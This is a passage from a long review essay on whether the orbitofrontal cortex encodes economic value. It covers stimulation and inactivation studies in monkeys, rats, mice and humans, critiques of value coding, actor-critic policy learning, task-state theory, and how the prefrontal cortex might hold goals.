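The effects of weak and strong current overlap. When the monkeys saw the offers in sequence, 50 microamps biased choices both toward the offer that was not on the screen and toward the juice with the wider range. Ballesta and colleagues give two possible reasons why a stronger current works against the visible offer. Cells that are already firing fast have less room to speed up, so the current adds more activity for the absent juice. A strong current can also replace a cell's natural spikes with its own, which removes some of the information about the visible juice. A later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022), reports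 that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without changing the offer values.

This is the best evidence so far that the brain uses a value signal in OFC to make choices. It shows that adding activity to OFC can sway a monkey's choice, but not that the monkey needs its OFC to choose. The added activity could influence a decision that other brain areas can make without OFC. To find out whether choice depends on OFC, researchers have to silence it.

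### Rats that choose without it

Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory taught rats a version of the juice task and got very different results. The rats chose between two symbols, each shown on a small touchscreen. A symbol's shape stood for a flavour of food pellet, such as banana or bacon, and its segments stood for the number of pellets. The researchers used a virus to make OFC neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that they could silence the neurons with light from an implanted fibre while the rat looked at the offers. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, silenced the lateral OFC, which most closely matches the area where Padoa-Schioppa records in monkeys. The rats chose between pellets as before, although in a separate test they no longer adjusted properly when a food lost its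 value.

Human brain scans often show value signals nearer the midline, so the researchers might have silenced the wrong part. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) used light to silence the medial OFC in six rats. The rats were indifferent between one pellet of the preferred flavour and about 1.65 of the other, whether the light was on or off, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. Their choices were also as consistent and as transitive as before. Yet the same treatment made rats give up sooner when each new pellet required more lever presses than the last, so the light clearly had an effect. The researchers suggest that several circuits compute value in parallel, and that a well-trained rat can still choose normally when any one of them is silenced.

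Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, tested whether these rats had simply memorised a response to every pair of pictures. They offered familiar pairs of flavours in combinations of amounts that the rats had never seen, such as three pellets against eight. The rats' choices fitted their established preferences from the first few trials, and silencing the lateral OFC made no difference. Memorised responses could not have covered the new combinations, so the rats were relying on something more general, which did not need the OFC at that moment.

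Silencing the lateral OFC did affect choices between new pairs of flavours. The rats knew each flavour well but had never had to choose between the two in a pair. Even with a working OFC, they took about 44 trials to settle on a stable rate of exchange, which is surprising if the brain already holds a value for each flavour on a common scale. With the lateral OFC silenced, their early choices were noisier and further from the preference they eventually reached, and they had not fully caught up by the end of a session of about 176 trials. After two more days of experience with the new pairs, silencing the same area in the same rats had no effect.

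The OFC was also necessary when the rats' appetites changed. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019) let rats eat a lot of one flavour before a session. If it was the flavour they liked less, their preference usually shifted away from it (in 10 of 11 sessions). If it was their favourite, their preference often shifted further towards it (in 9 of 13). With the lateral OFC silenced, the rats could still choose and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, but the direction of the shift no longer depended on which flavour they preferred.

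### Mice, and a task that separates learning from choosing

In mice, silencing the OFC disrupted even familiar choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, trained mice to choose between water and sugar water, with the smell on each side indicating the drink and the strength of the smell indicating the amount. They then used light to excite inhibitory neurons, which shut down the lateral OFC. In all seven mice, choices became noisier and the relative value of the drinks fluctuated from session to session. Most of the mice fell back on simpler patterns, such as favouring one side or repeating their last choice. Light had no such effect in three control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

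Kuwabara and colleagues argue that the 2017 rat experiment may not have fully silenced the OFC. Exciting inhibitory neurons often shuts an area down more completely than the method used in the rats. The rats also did the choice test before the devaluation test, so the virus had more time to work before the devaluation test, where silencing had an effect. These objections are reasonable, but the 2020 rat study largely resolves them. In that study, silencing disrupted choices between new pairs but had no effect in the same animals days later. If the virus had been slow to start working, the effect should have grown over those days.

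The mouse study has weaknesses too. The virus spread into neighbouring areas, and the task depended on smell, so some of the impairment may have been in the mice's ability to recognise what was on offer. A statistical analysis suggested that the lateral OFC was responsible, but it compared only five animals.

A problem with the juice and pellet tasks is that an animal learns about the same options it chooses between. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used a task that separates learning from choosing. A rat picked one of two choice ports. One usually (80 per cent of the time) opened the left outcome port, and the other usually opened the right one. The rat then had to go to whichever outcome port had opened, where it might get water. One outcome port gave water on 80 per cent of visits and the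 other on 20 per cent, and these odds switched without warning.

A rat in this task chooses between the choice ports, never between the outcome ports. It learns how good the outcome ports are and has to work out the values of the choice ports from that. If OFC activity drives choice, it should mostly reflect the values of the choice ports. Of 477 recordings from single neurons or small clusters, 36 per cent reflected the value of the outcome port the rat was visiting. Only 7 per cent reflected the difference in value between the choice ports, and 13 per cent reflected the value of the port the rat had chosen.

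Silencing the OFC supported the same conclusion. When Miller and colleagues silenced it while the rat was at the outcome port, the next choice was less well planned, but silencing it between the outcome and the next choice had no detectable effect. After silencing at the outcome port, the reward the rat had just received influenced its next choice as much as usual, but rewards from the two trials before that counted for less. A simulated rat showed the same pattern when the researchers weakened its stored estimate of the outcome port's value during learning. That estimate summarizes past rewards, so weakening it during learning reduces the influence of earlier rewards but not of the latest one. The researchers conclude that the OFC sends expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

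However, the only reward in this task was a fixed amount of water, so the rats never had to choose between different kinds of goods. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the OFC might have a special role in such choices, although the pellet experiments are evidence against this, at least in rats.

### Monkeys and people who have had enough

Some of the clearest effects of losing the OFC appear when an animal is full. In the standard test for monkeys, some objects hide one food and others hide another. The monkey eats as much as it wants of one food and then chooses between the objects. A healthy monkey avoids the objects that hide the food it is tired of. In 2004, Alicia Izquierdo, Robin Suda and Elisabeth Murray reported that monkeys with OFC damage on both sides were much worse at this. In 2013, Peter Rudebeck and colleagues found that even lesions that spare the fibres passing through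 the OFC impaired monkeys' ability to update values.

In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection in the primate orbitofrontal cortex*, Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015) used a drug to temporarily silence parts of the OFC in five monkeys, either before or after the monkeys filled up on one food. Silencing area 13, toward the back of the OFC, impaired later choices only if the area was inactive while the monkeys ate. Silencing area 11, further forward, impaired choices only if it happened after the meal. This suggests that area 13 helps update the value of a food and area 11 helps use the new value to choose an object.

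That division may not hold, because in 2011 Elizabeth West and colleagues found that silencing area 13 only during the choices was enough to stop monkeys from avoiding the food they were tired of. The results may differ because the drug reached slightly different tissue in the two studies. Both studies still indicate that a monkey needs a working OFC to act on a food's new value.

James Howard and colleagues (2020) found something similar in people. They could not reach the OFC directly with magnetic pulses from outside the skull, so they stimulated a site on the side of the frontal lobe that is strongly connected to it. Volunteers had learned which pictures predicted which food smells, and then ate a meal that made one of the smells less appealing. After sham stimulation, people avoided the pictures that predicted that smell, but after real stimulation they kept choosing them, even though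 the meal had reduced the smell's appeal just as much. They seem to have failed to connect the pictures with the current value of the smell they predicted. However, the pulses affected a whole network, so the effect may not come from the OFC alone.

Studies of people with brain damage address a broader question, whether someone can have consistent preferences without the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Damage there usually extends into the OFC. Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) asked people to choose between bundles of goods and found that those with vmPFC damage more often made contradictory choices, which no single set of values could explain. This seemed to show that people need the vmPFC to choose by value.

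Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable (2022) pointed out that such contradictions can also come from noise. Suppose a person prefers chocolate bar A to B, B to C, and A to C, but picks the preferred bar only 70 per cent of the time. If the three choices are independent, they will be intransitive about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for someone who picks the preferred bar 95 per cent of the time. To tell noise from true inconsistency, an experimenter has to offer the same pairs many times.

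Yu, Dana and Kable studied how people with vmPFC damage chose among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Their choices were more variable than other people's, but each person's choices fitted a transitive set of preferences. So the damage seems to make values less reliable without destroying the order of preference. If the brain kept its only record of what a person likes in the vmPFC, we would expect the damage to disrupt choices much more.

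### Why do the experiments disagree?

The simplest explanation, a difference between species, doesn't fit the results well. Mice are much more closely related to rats than monkeys are, yet mice needed the lateral OFC for familiar choices and rats did not. Monkeys don't always need it either. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys with fibre-sparing damage to both OFC and vmPFC learned and chose normally among three options with changing odds of reward.

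Differences between parts of the OFC probably explain some of the conflict. The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* describes how monkeys depend on area 47/12o, at the outer edge of the OFC, but not on areas 11 and 13, to learn which choice led to which reward. Miller and colleagues suggest that the rodent OFC may combine the functions of both area 47/12o and areas 11 and 13, which would help explain why they found a learning signal where Ballesta and colleagues found a choice signal. Even within rodents, the role of the lateral OFC depends on the test. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex dissociates outcome devaluation and reversal learning deficits*, found that rats with lesions there failed to adjust to a devalued food when a cue predicted it, but adjusted normally when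 they had to act to get it.

Training matters as well. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the mice were vulnerable because they had learned about only one pair of drinks. But the mice had practised that choice for at least five days before the experiments, whereas the rats needed only two extra days with a new pair before they could do without the lateral OFC. If training explains the difference, the important factor must be experience with many different goods rather than just the number of trials. Such experience might teach an animal how to fit a new good in among the others.

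The most convincing explanation is that the brain needs the OFC when it has to work out a value afresh. This would account for the results from rats offered new pairs of flavours, rats that had just eaten, and monkeys and people who had grown tired of a food. On this view, the coffee drinker could order her usual without a working OFC, but she might struggle with a menu of unfamiliar drinks, or order a fourth cup she no longer wants. Miller and colleagues propose that their results may fit too, if the OFC helps to revise an animal's strategy. In their task, this would happen after each reward, and in a juice task it might happen while the animal is looking at the offers.

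The mice remain an awkward exception, but the stimulation results in monkeys need not be. If several circuits contribute to a familiar choice, extra spikes in the OFC could change that choice even though the other circuits could produce it without the OFC. A monkey's preference for grape juice would then depend partly on a value signal that other processes use, and partly on something outside the OFC that maintains the preference when that signal is gone.

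## Is the signal really value?

A monkey that sees a juice it likes tends to look at it more, become more alert and reach for it faster. A neuron involved in any of these reactions could fire more as the juice gets better without representing what the juice is worth. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) goes further and argues that the brain may not compute values at all in many of the experiments that seem to reveal them.

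Hayden and Niv define value narrowly, as a single number for the worth of one item, on a common scale for food, water and free time. The scale is cardinal, so it gives distances as well as an order. For example, coffee might be twice as far above water as tea is. The number also doesn't depend on the other options, so adding cake to the menu shouldn't change the value of coffee. Hayden and Niv accept that people may be able to work out such numbers when they have to, but they deny that people and animals normally choose this way.

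Many choices don't seem to require assigning a value to each option. Offered an orange or a car, someone who is very thirsty may take the orange and someone who has to get across town will take the car, and neither has to work out what both are worth. Hayden and Niv also point out that shoppers spend longer choosing a brand of tuna than the saving could justify, which is odd if their brains routinely convert time and money into one currency. This is weak evidence, because a brain could use a common currency badly. A better reason for caution is that economic theorists have mostly treated value as a convenient description of choices. Milton Friedman compared the economic agent to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry, though he doesn't need to know it.

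### What else could the neurons be tracking?

Hayden and Niv list other things that could be mistaken for value besides attention, alertness and vigour: surprise, how informative a cue is, and which particular reward is coming. Experimenters can control for some of these, and the juice experiments separated value from movement direction. But researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will be correlated with it.

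Neurons that encode the identity of a reward can look as if they encode its value. Suppose that each neuron responds with an arbitrary strength to each of three rewards. Three responses can be ranked in six orders, so by chance about one neuron in six would fire most for the best reward, less for the middle one and least for the worst, and another one in six would show the reverse. An experimenter could mistake this third of the neurons for value cells, whose firing rises or falls with value. Recordings from the OFC contain both kinds, along with a majority of neurons that show no relation to value. The coincidence becomes much less likely with more options, falling to one neuron in twelve with four. It is therefore a serious worry for experiments with a few fixed rewards, but less so for experiments with many different offers.

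Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, show that a network that computes value can also contain this mixture of units whose activity rises with value and units whose activity falls. In their simulation, one layer of units encodes an item's features and a second layer combines them. A downstream cell then computes the item's value as a weighted sum of the second layer's activity, with some negative weights. When they tuned the network to match the weak positive correlation with value in human recordings, activity rose with value in about 50 to 66 per cent of its units, compared with 54 per cent of cells in one set of monkey recordings. The mixture is therefore poor evidence for either side.

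Another objection is that a neuron's response to an option can depend on what else is available. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, OFC neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was a better reward, A, but strongly when the alternative was a worse one, C. Defenders of value coding attribute such results to range adaptation. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to say that the neurons signal relative preference. The signal would then come after the options had been compared, so it would not be the input to that comparison.

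Timing can help to decide between adaptation and comparison. Adaptation is gradual, so if a response changed fully from one trial to the next as the alternative changed, that would suggest comparison. The evidence is mixed. The menu invariance in the juice experiments counts against comparison, but when experimenters show two options one after the other, responses to the second option in several frontal areas tend to follow the difference in value between the two.

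Relative preference also cannot explain how people rate a single item. Pessiglione and Daunizeau argue that to say how much she would like a snack, with no other snack in view, a person needs an absolute position on a scale. Hayden and Niv would answer that different ways of asking for a person's values give inconsistent results, and they cite the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who proposed that people construct preferences when asked for them. But a temporary value constructed in response to a question is still a value, so Lichtenstein and Slovic's proposal counts much less against the idea that the brain computes values as needed than against the idea that it stores one for every good.

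### Value, preference and a test by addition

Hayden and Niv argue that even neurons whose activity perfectly matched an animal's choices could encode either value or preference. To tell which, researchers would have to change what the animal prefers without changing what the options are worth. Tom Schonberg and colleagues have shifted people's preferences by directing their attention to certain items, with no change in the reward. Activity in supposed value areas also shifts, which Hayden and Niv count as evidence against the view that these areas encode value.

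This argument assumes that the items' worth stayed the same. Schonberg and colleagues took the opposite view in the title of a 2014 paper, "Changing value through cued approach". If subjective value is whatever a person's choices reveal, then a lasting change in choices is a change in value. Hayden and Niv call this difficulty the neuroeconomic relativity problem, because there is no outside frame of reference against which to measure value. They are right that explaining every quirk of choice by a new value would make the concept empty. But the problem is just as serious for their own test, which needs a measure of worth that doesn't depend on preference.

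Their other test avoids this problem because it relies on the fact that values can be added. In a 2016 experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, pictures stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and a statistical classifier could identify the amount from OFC activity. But the classifier might have learned four separate identities rather than four points on a scale. Hayden and Niv propose showing the monkey two 0.05 pictures together for the first time. The activity should resemble the response to the single 0.10 picture if the neurons encode value, but there is no reason it should if they encode identity. In 2021, they knew of nobody who had run this test.

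The nearest thing is an experiment with bundles of two juices. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, recorded from 694 OFC neurons and tested each with an average of 15 bundles. In one case, a monkey would give up 0.5 millilitres of blackcurrant juice to gain 0.3 of grape, and a neuron responded about equally to the bundles before and after that trade. Some neurons also responded more to a preferred bundle that had less blackcurrant than one alternative and less grape than another, so they could not have been tracking the amount of either juice alone. Other neurons encoded the two juices separately. Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, scanned people's brains as they chose between bundles of two milkshakes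 and reported similar signals in areas including the striatum and medial OFC.

The bundles are a stricter test than the two pictures in one respect, because they require a trade between different goods. Two 0.05 pictures signal the same volume of juice as one 0.10 picture, so a neuron could pass the two-picture test by tracking volume. But the bundles don't show what happens when an animal first sees two familiar offers together, which is what Hayden and Niv want to know. The bundle results make it hard to maintain that OFC never contains a combined value signal, although animals may use such a signal only in some kinds of choice.

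### Choice rules that need no value

Psychologists have described many ways of choosing that never give an option an overall score. With the priority heuristic, a person compares the options on one feature, stops if that settles the choice, and otherwise moves on to the next. This rule reproduces many of the oddities in how people choose between gambles, including some intransitive choices.

Someone looking for a flat might instead compare two at a time and pick the one that wins on more features. Suppose flat A is the cheapest, then B, then C. B is the largest, then C, then A. C has the best neighbourhood, then A, then B. A beats B on price and neighbourhood, B beats C on price and size, and C beats A on size and neighbourhood. Each preference is clear, but no set of fixed values for the flats could produce all three.

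A system that follows such rules can still contain signals that look like value. Hayden and Niv give the example of a swarm of honeybees choosing a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 features that matter to the bees, such as size and exposure to wind. A scout samples only three or four of these features, and poorly, then returns to signal how good the site seemed. Sites compete for scouts, and those that attract more scouts become more likely to attract others. A researcher who recorded a scout's signals would find that they correlated with the quality of the site, although no bee had worked out its overall value.

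OFC neurons may take part in something similar. Perkins and Rich recorded 322 of them in two monkeys that chose between drinks differing in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each drink appeared as two bars, one for each attribute, so the researchers could tell from eye movements which attribute a monkey was looking at. At any given time, about 10 per cent of the neurons encoded the integrated value of the chosen drink, which combines sweetness and probability, and almost none encoded that of the rejected drink. Between 20 and 30 per cent encoded a single attribute.

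The monkeys' behaviour also suggested that they compared the drinks attribute by attribute. Each bar's colour showed whether taller meant better or worse. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and the two probability bars did too. Their accuracy did not suffer when the rules differed within each drink but matched across drinks. We would expect this if they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, rather than first adding up each drink's value.

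The neural comparison depended on where the monkeys were looking. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at one drink's sweetness bar, neurons tended to fire more if that drink was sweet and less if the other one was. When the monkey looked at the other bar, the effects of the two drinks switched. At most about 10 per cent of neurons individually showed this pattern for each attribute, but simulated neurons whose firing did not depend on gaze did not produce it.

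These results count against the idea that OFC chooses by comparing two integrated values, at least in this task. They count less against a common currency. Perkins and Rich found that a weighted sum of the two attributes described the monkeys' choices well. If S is sweetness, P is probability and the two w's are the weights a monkey gives them, then

(w_S · S_A + w_P · P_A) − (w_S · S_B + w_P · P_B) = w_S · (S_A − S_B) + w_P · (P_A − P_B)

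The left side adds up each drink's merits and then compares the drinks, while the right side compares the drinks on each attribute and then adds the differences. Both give the same answer, so we can't tell from choices alone which calculation the brain performs. Both also use weights to trade sweetness against probability. If drink A is sweeter and drink B is more likely to arrive, the brain has to put the two differences on the same scale or ignore one of them.

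Attribute comparison also works best when the options share attributes. Three drops of apple juice and one drop of grape can be compared on quantity, but that comparison doesn't determine how many drops of apple make up for losing the grape. Perkins and Rich suggest that such choices might require integrated values, and that the evidence that the brain compares integrated values is better for the vmPFC than for the OFC.

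People may also differ in how they compare options. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that activity in the striatum matched the strategy that best explained each person's choices, either comparing whole options or comparing their attributes. A drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their usual strategy. If people do differ in this way, there may be no single answer to whether the human value signal is integrated.

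### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv offer an account of how animals could choose well without values. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, a policy is the rule or tendency that links situations to actions. Some algorithms estimate the value of each action and derive a policy from those values, while others adjust the policy directly.

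One algorithm of the second kind, the actor-critic, has two parts. The critic learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole, and the actor learns which action to take there. In a simple version, after each action the system compares the reward it received, r, with the critic's expectation, V, and uses the difference to adjust both V and the weight w of the action it took:

δ = r − V

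V ← V + α · δ

w ← w + β · δ

Here α and β are small numbers that set the speed of learning. A positive δ makes the action more likely next time, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

Hayden and Niv consider four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. At first the actor chooses at random, so the critic's estimate settles at about 2.25 drops. The first action then gives a δ of −1.25, the second −0.25, and the third and fourth +0.75 each. The actor chooses the last two more and more often, the critic's estimate rises toward 3, and their δ shrinks toward zero. If the third action's weight happens to exceed the fourth's, the actor takes the third more often and the difference grows. The weights can end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent now gets as much juice as possible, but no one could learn from these weights that the second action yields twice as much as the first, or that the fourth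 yields as much as the third.

The coffee drinker might have learned her morning routine this way. She would tend strongly to walk to the kitchen at ten because walking there has turned out better than expected, and her brain would store no figure for how much coffee is worth to her.

This account still contains two quantities that look like value. One is the critic's V, although it applies to the whole situation rather than to any option in it. The other is the reward, r. If coffee, praise and an early finish can all train the same actor, the brain must put them on one scale to calculate δ. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this possibility but reply that such a scale need not have the consistency that economists expect of value.

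Gardner and colleagues' rats could choose among new combinations of amounts, which requires more than a learned response to each pair of pictures. A policy that takes flavour and amount as inputs could cover new combinations, but it might then need an internal signal similar to value, perhaps like the value-like units in Battista and colleagues' networks. So an agent could learn a policy directly and still end up representing value.

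Experiments with people give the policy account some support. In 2011, Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw showed people the outcomes of both the option they had picked and the one they had rejected. The participants' choices and striatal activity suggested that they adjusted the two options in opposite directions, as if learning which to favour rather than how much each one paid.

In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) tested what people carry over from one context to another. People learned about symbols in fixed pairs. In a winning pair, the better symbol won them 50 cents on 75 per cent of tries and the worse one on 25 per cent. In a losing pair, the better symbol cost them 50 cents on 25 per cent of tries and the worse one on 75 per cent. The researchers then re-paired the symbols and asked people to choose the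 more valuable one.

The worse winning symbol earns 12.5 cents per try on average, and the better losing symbol loses 12.5 cents. Yet people who had seen feedback on both symbols in each pair while learning chose the better losing symbol more often. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence of policy learning, because people had learned to favour the better losing symbol and avoid the worse winning one. But policy learning alone does not explain the results either, because people clearly preferred the better winning symbol to the better losing one in the final test, even though they had chosen the two about equally often during training.

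Palminteri and colleagues conclude that people learn values relative to the context. The average outcome is a gain of 25 cents in the winning pair and a loss of 25 cents in the losing pair. If people subtract 70 per cent of that average from each symbol's worth, the worse winning symbol is worth −5 cents, the better losing symbol +5 and the better winning symbol +20, which matches the order of people's preferences. The first two values were almost exactly the same in the fitted model. Relative values also explained activity in the vmPFC and striatum better than absolute ones did. This kind of value doesn't meet Hayden and Niv's definition, because it depends on which other options an option was learned alongside, but it is still a graded quantity attached to the option and not just a tendency to choose it.

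### A map of the situation

A different account starts from the many other things OFC neurons encode, including locations, rules, confidence and the identity of rewards. *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) argues that the area mainly represents where an animal is in a task and what leads to what. On this task-state theory, OFC holds a map of situations from which an animal can work out value, among other things. A state can include facts that can't be seen at the moment. For the coffee drinker, these might be that the machine broke yesterday, or that she has already had three cups.

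In an experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, people saw a face and a house superimposed and judged the age of one of them. They had to switch to the other after the age changed, so they needed to remember the previous trial. The task had 16 states, which the researchers could identify from OFC activity better than chance. In another experiment, rats followed two sequences of smells that shared a middle portion, with the same chance of reward at each step. OFC neurons distinguished the sequences even where the smell and the value were identical.

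The most direct evidence comes from learning without reward. Rats first experience two neutral cues together. Later, one of the cues comes to predict food, and normal rats infer that the other does too. Silencing the OFC during the first phase, before any food has appeared, prevents that inference. A signal for the value of options seems unlikely to matter at that point.

Lesion results also challenge task-state theory. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes an experiment by Mark Baxter and colleagues in which monkeys had to pick images from one group four times in a row to earn a reward, and then pick one from another group. Nothing on the screen showed which stage they had reached. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones, so they could keep track of a hidden state without an intact OFC. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex,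 on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, also represent task states and may have tracked the stage instead.

Findings on reversal learning, in which the good and bad options swap places, complicate both the value theory and the task-state theory of the OFC. Older studies found that animals with OFC damage were slower to adapt after the swap. Task-state theorists proposed that, without a separate state for "after the swap", these animals had to overwrite what they had learned before. But more recent lesion studies found no such deficit. Barack treats this as a challenge to value theory, since animals without an OFC still updated which option was good. The newer results also remove part of the original case for task states.

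Defenders of value coding have two main replies. Padoa-Schioppa distinguishes the values animals use to choose from those they use to learn, and regards evidence about learning as irrelevant. This protects the theory but would limit it mostly to choices between goods the animal already knows. Pessiglione and Daunizeau instead treat task features as the inputs OFC uses to construct value, so researchers should expect to find both task features and value there. Task-state theorists mostly accept that OFC represents value among other things. In one of the rat experiments, researchers could separate neural activity related to current value from activity related to position in the sequence. That helps the case for explicit value more than it hurts it, because value can be part of a map of the task and still be separable from the rest.

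### This food, or this aim

A desire cannot consist only of a value on a common scale, because that value doesn't specify what the person wants. *Wanting this, not that* (Charbonneau and Rich, 2026) gives the example of a child who is driven past a favourite burger restaurant and told there is food at home. The meal at home may be just as filling and nearly as tasty, but it isn't what the child now wants.

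*Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* (Witkowski, Henein and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 30 hungry people. For each person, the researchers chose two food smells, such as orange and popcorn, that the person found about equally pleasant. The person then learned that two abstract symbols predicted one smell and two others predicted the other. On a later day, people saw two of the symbols and then chose between two cartoon planets, each offering one of the smells. When both symbols predicted orange, people tended to choose the planet that offered orange.

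When the symbols conflicted, people chose each smell about half the time. The researchers compared activity in the lateral OFC just before these choices with patterns recorded while people learned about the symbols. People were more likely to choose the smell whose pattern the activity more closely resembled. The nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation, seemed to affect how much the expectation of a smell influenced action. When this area was more active, the expectation in the OFC was more closely related to signals for the chosen action in the anterior cingulate cortex.

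The link between OFC activity and choice is promising but not secure. When Witkowski and colleagues used other participants' data to decide which part of the lateral OFC to examine, the main result narrowly missed statistical significance, though a version that controlled for the appearance of the symbols remained significant. A value theorist could also say that seeing the orange symbol briefly makes orange worth more, which pleasantness ratings taken at another time would miss. Either way, these expectations identify a particular outcome, which a value alone does not. If the coffee drinker has a state that means "coffee", it probably resembles these patterns more than a chosen value cell, which would respond equally to any drink she liked as much.

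Value signals in human brain scans may also depend on what a person is trying to do. In nearly all experiments on value, people try to pick the best option, so the more valuable an option is, the better it fits their aim. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* by showing people four products and asking them to choose the best in some blocks and the worst in others. When all the products were good, people were faster to choose the best but slower to choose the worst.

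Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum showed a similar reversal. It rose when the chosen product suited the current aim better than the others, even if that aim was to find the worst. The study found no area where activity, regardless of the aim, tracked how much more rewarding the chosen product was than the rest. These results seriously challenge the interpretation of activity in these areas as simple desire for the chosen item.

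But the same areas also tracked how good the four products were overall, whichever task people were doing. Frömer and colleagues suggest that this signal comes from an automatic appraisal made alongside the choice. To find the worst product, a person still has to know how good each one is, so some part of the brain must have had that information before the brain could work out how well each product fit the aim.

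### Which results would separate the readings?

The actor-critic example suggests a behavioural test. Researchers could train an animal on four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops, then offer it only the first two. An animal that has learned values should immediately prefer the action that yields 2 drops, while one whose policy weights have ended at 0, 0, 1 and 0 should have no preference until it learns more. If offered only the two 3-drop actions, the value learner should be indifferent and the policy learner should strongly prefer one. Training would have to continue until the weights had settled, because early in learning a policy still reflects some differences in reward.

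Researchers could combine the bundle experiment and the addition test while recording neural activity. They would find a single reward that an animal values as much as a certain amount of grape juice plus a certain amount of blackcurrant, then show the animal those two amounts together for the first time. Under a common-currency code, the value-related part of OFC activity should be the same for the new bundle as for the single reward, while activity related to the rewards' identity should differ. If the activity instead reflected a learned response to particular pictures, there would be no reason to expect a match.

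Offers that share no attributes would test Perkins and Rich's account. If OFC neurons still compared the offers as a monkey looked back and forth, they could not be comparing them on a shared attribute. If the comparison appeared only in the vmPFC, that would support a division of labour between the two areas.

The task of choosing the worst would be more informative with electrodes in a monkey's OFC than with a scanner. A monkey might learn that, after a certain signal, it must pick the juice it likes less to get the one it likes more. An offer value cell for grape juice should keep firing more for larger amounts of grape under either rule, whereas a cell that encodes fit with the current aim should fire less for larger amounts after the signal.

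## Where does the brain hold its current goal?

A person can value an option without currently trying to get it. The coffee drinker may value coffee as much during a meeting as after it, so a value signal that stayed constant all morning could not explain why she gets up at eleven, when the meeting ends, rather than at half past ten.

If the brain explicitly represents a current goal, some brain state should last as long as the goal does, even without visible reminders. If a person's goal is to reach the kitchen, that state should be the same whichever route she takes, and disturbing it should send her to the wrong place. Researchers have mostly looked for such a state in the lateral prefrontal cortex, using tests of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds.

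### Naming the ink

In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word printed in a different colour, such as GREEN in red ink, and has to name the ink colour. This is hard because practised readers read words automatically, so the response "green" tends to override "red". The neuroscientists Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen use the task to explain their influential theory of goals in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (2001).

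One model network has two pathways to the spoken answer, one from the printed word and one from the ink colour. The word pathway is stronger because people have had more practice at reading than at naming colours. The network also has two control units, one for colour and one for words, and each sends extra input to the middle of its own pathway.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose the word GREEN is printed in red ink, and each unit in the middle of a pathway passes on only the amount by which its input exceeds 4. The word sends 6 to the "green" unit in the word pathway, which passes on 2. The ink sends 3 to the "red" unit in the colour pathway, which passes on nothing, so the network answers "green". If the colour control unit adds 4 to both units in the colour pathway, the "red" unit has 7 and passes on 3. The "green" unit in that pathway has 4 and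 passes on nothing. The network then answers "red", because 3 is more than the 2 from the word pathway.

The control unit boosts both colours equally, so it carries no information about the right answer. It stands for "colour" rather than "red", and would work just as well for the word RED in green ink. Miller and Cohen propose that sustained patterns of prefrontal activity do the same job in the brain. They compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who sets the route but doesn't carry the passengers. For example, while a visitor to England keeps in mind where she is, her prefrontal activity favours looking right before she crosses the road. If that activity fades, she looks left out of habit. After enough crossings, the pathway for looking right is strong enough to work without it.

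Brain scans fit this account fairly well. Miller and Cohen describe an experiment by MacDonald and colleagues in which people learned several seconds in advance whether to read the next word or name its colour. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex rose before the word appeared, and rose more when the task was to name the colour.

In the model, the control unit carries information about the task, can change while everything else stays the same, and acts on other processes. Whether it represents a goal, in the sense of an outcome, is less clear. Miller and Cohen call the same kind of pattern a rule, an attentional template or a goal, depending on what it influences. But a pattern could favour the colour pathway without representing any result the person wants, such as a high score.

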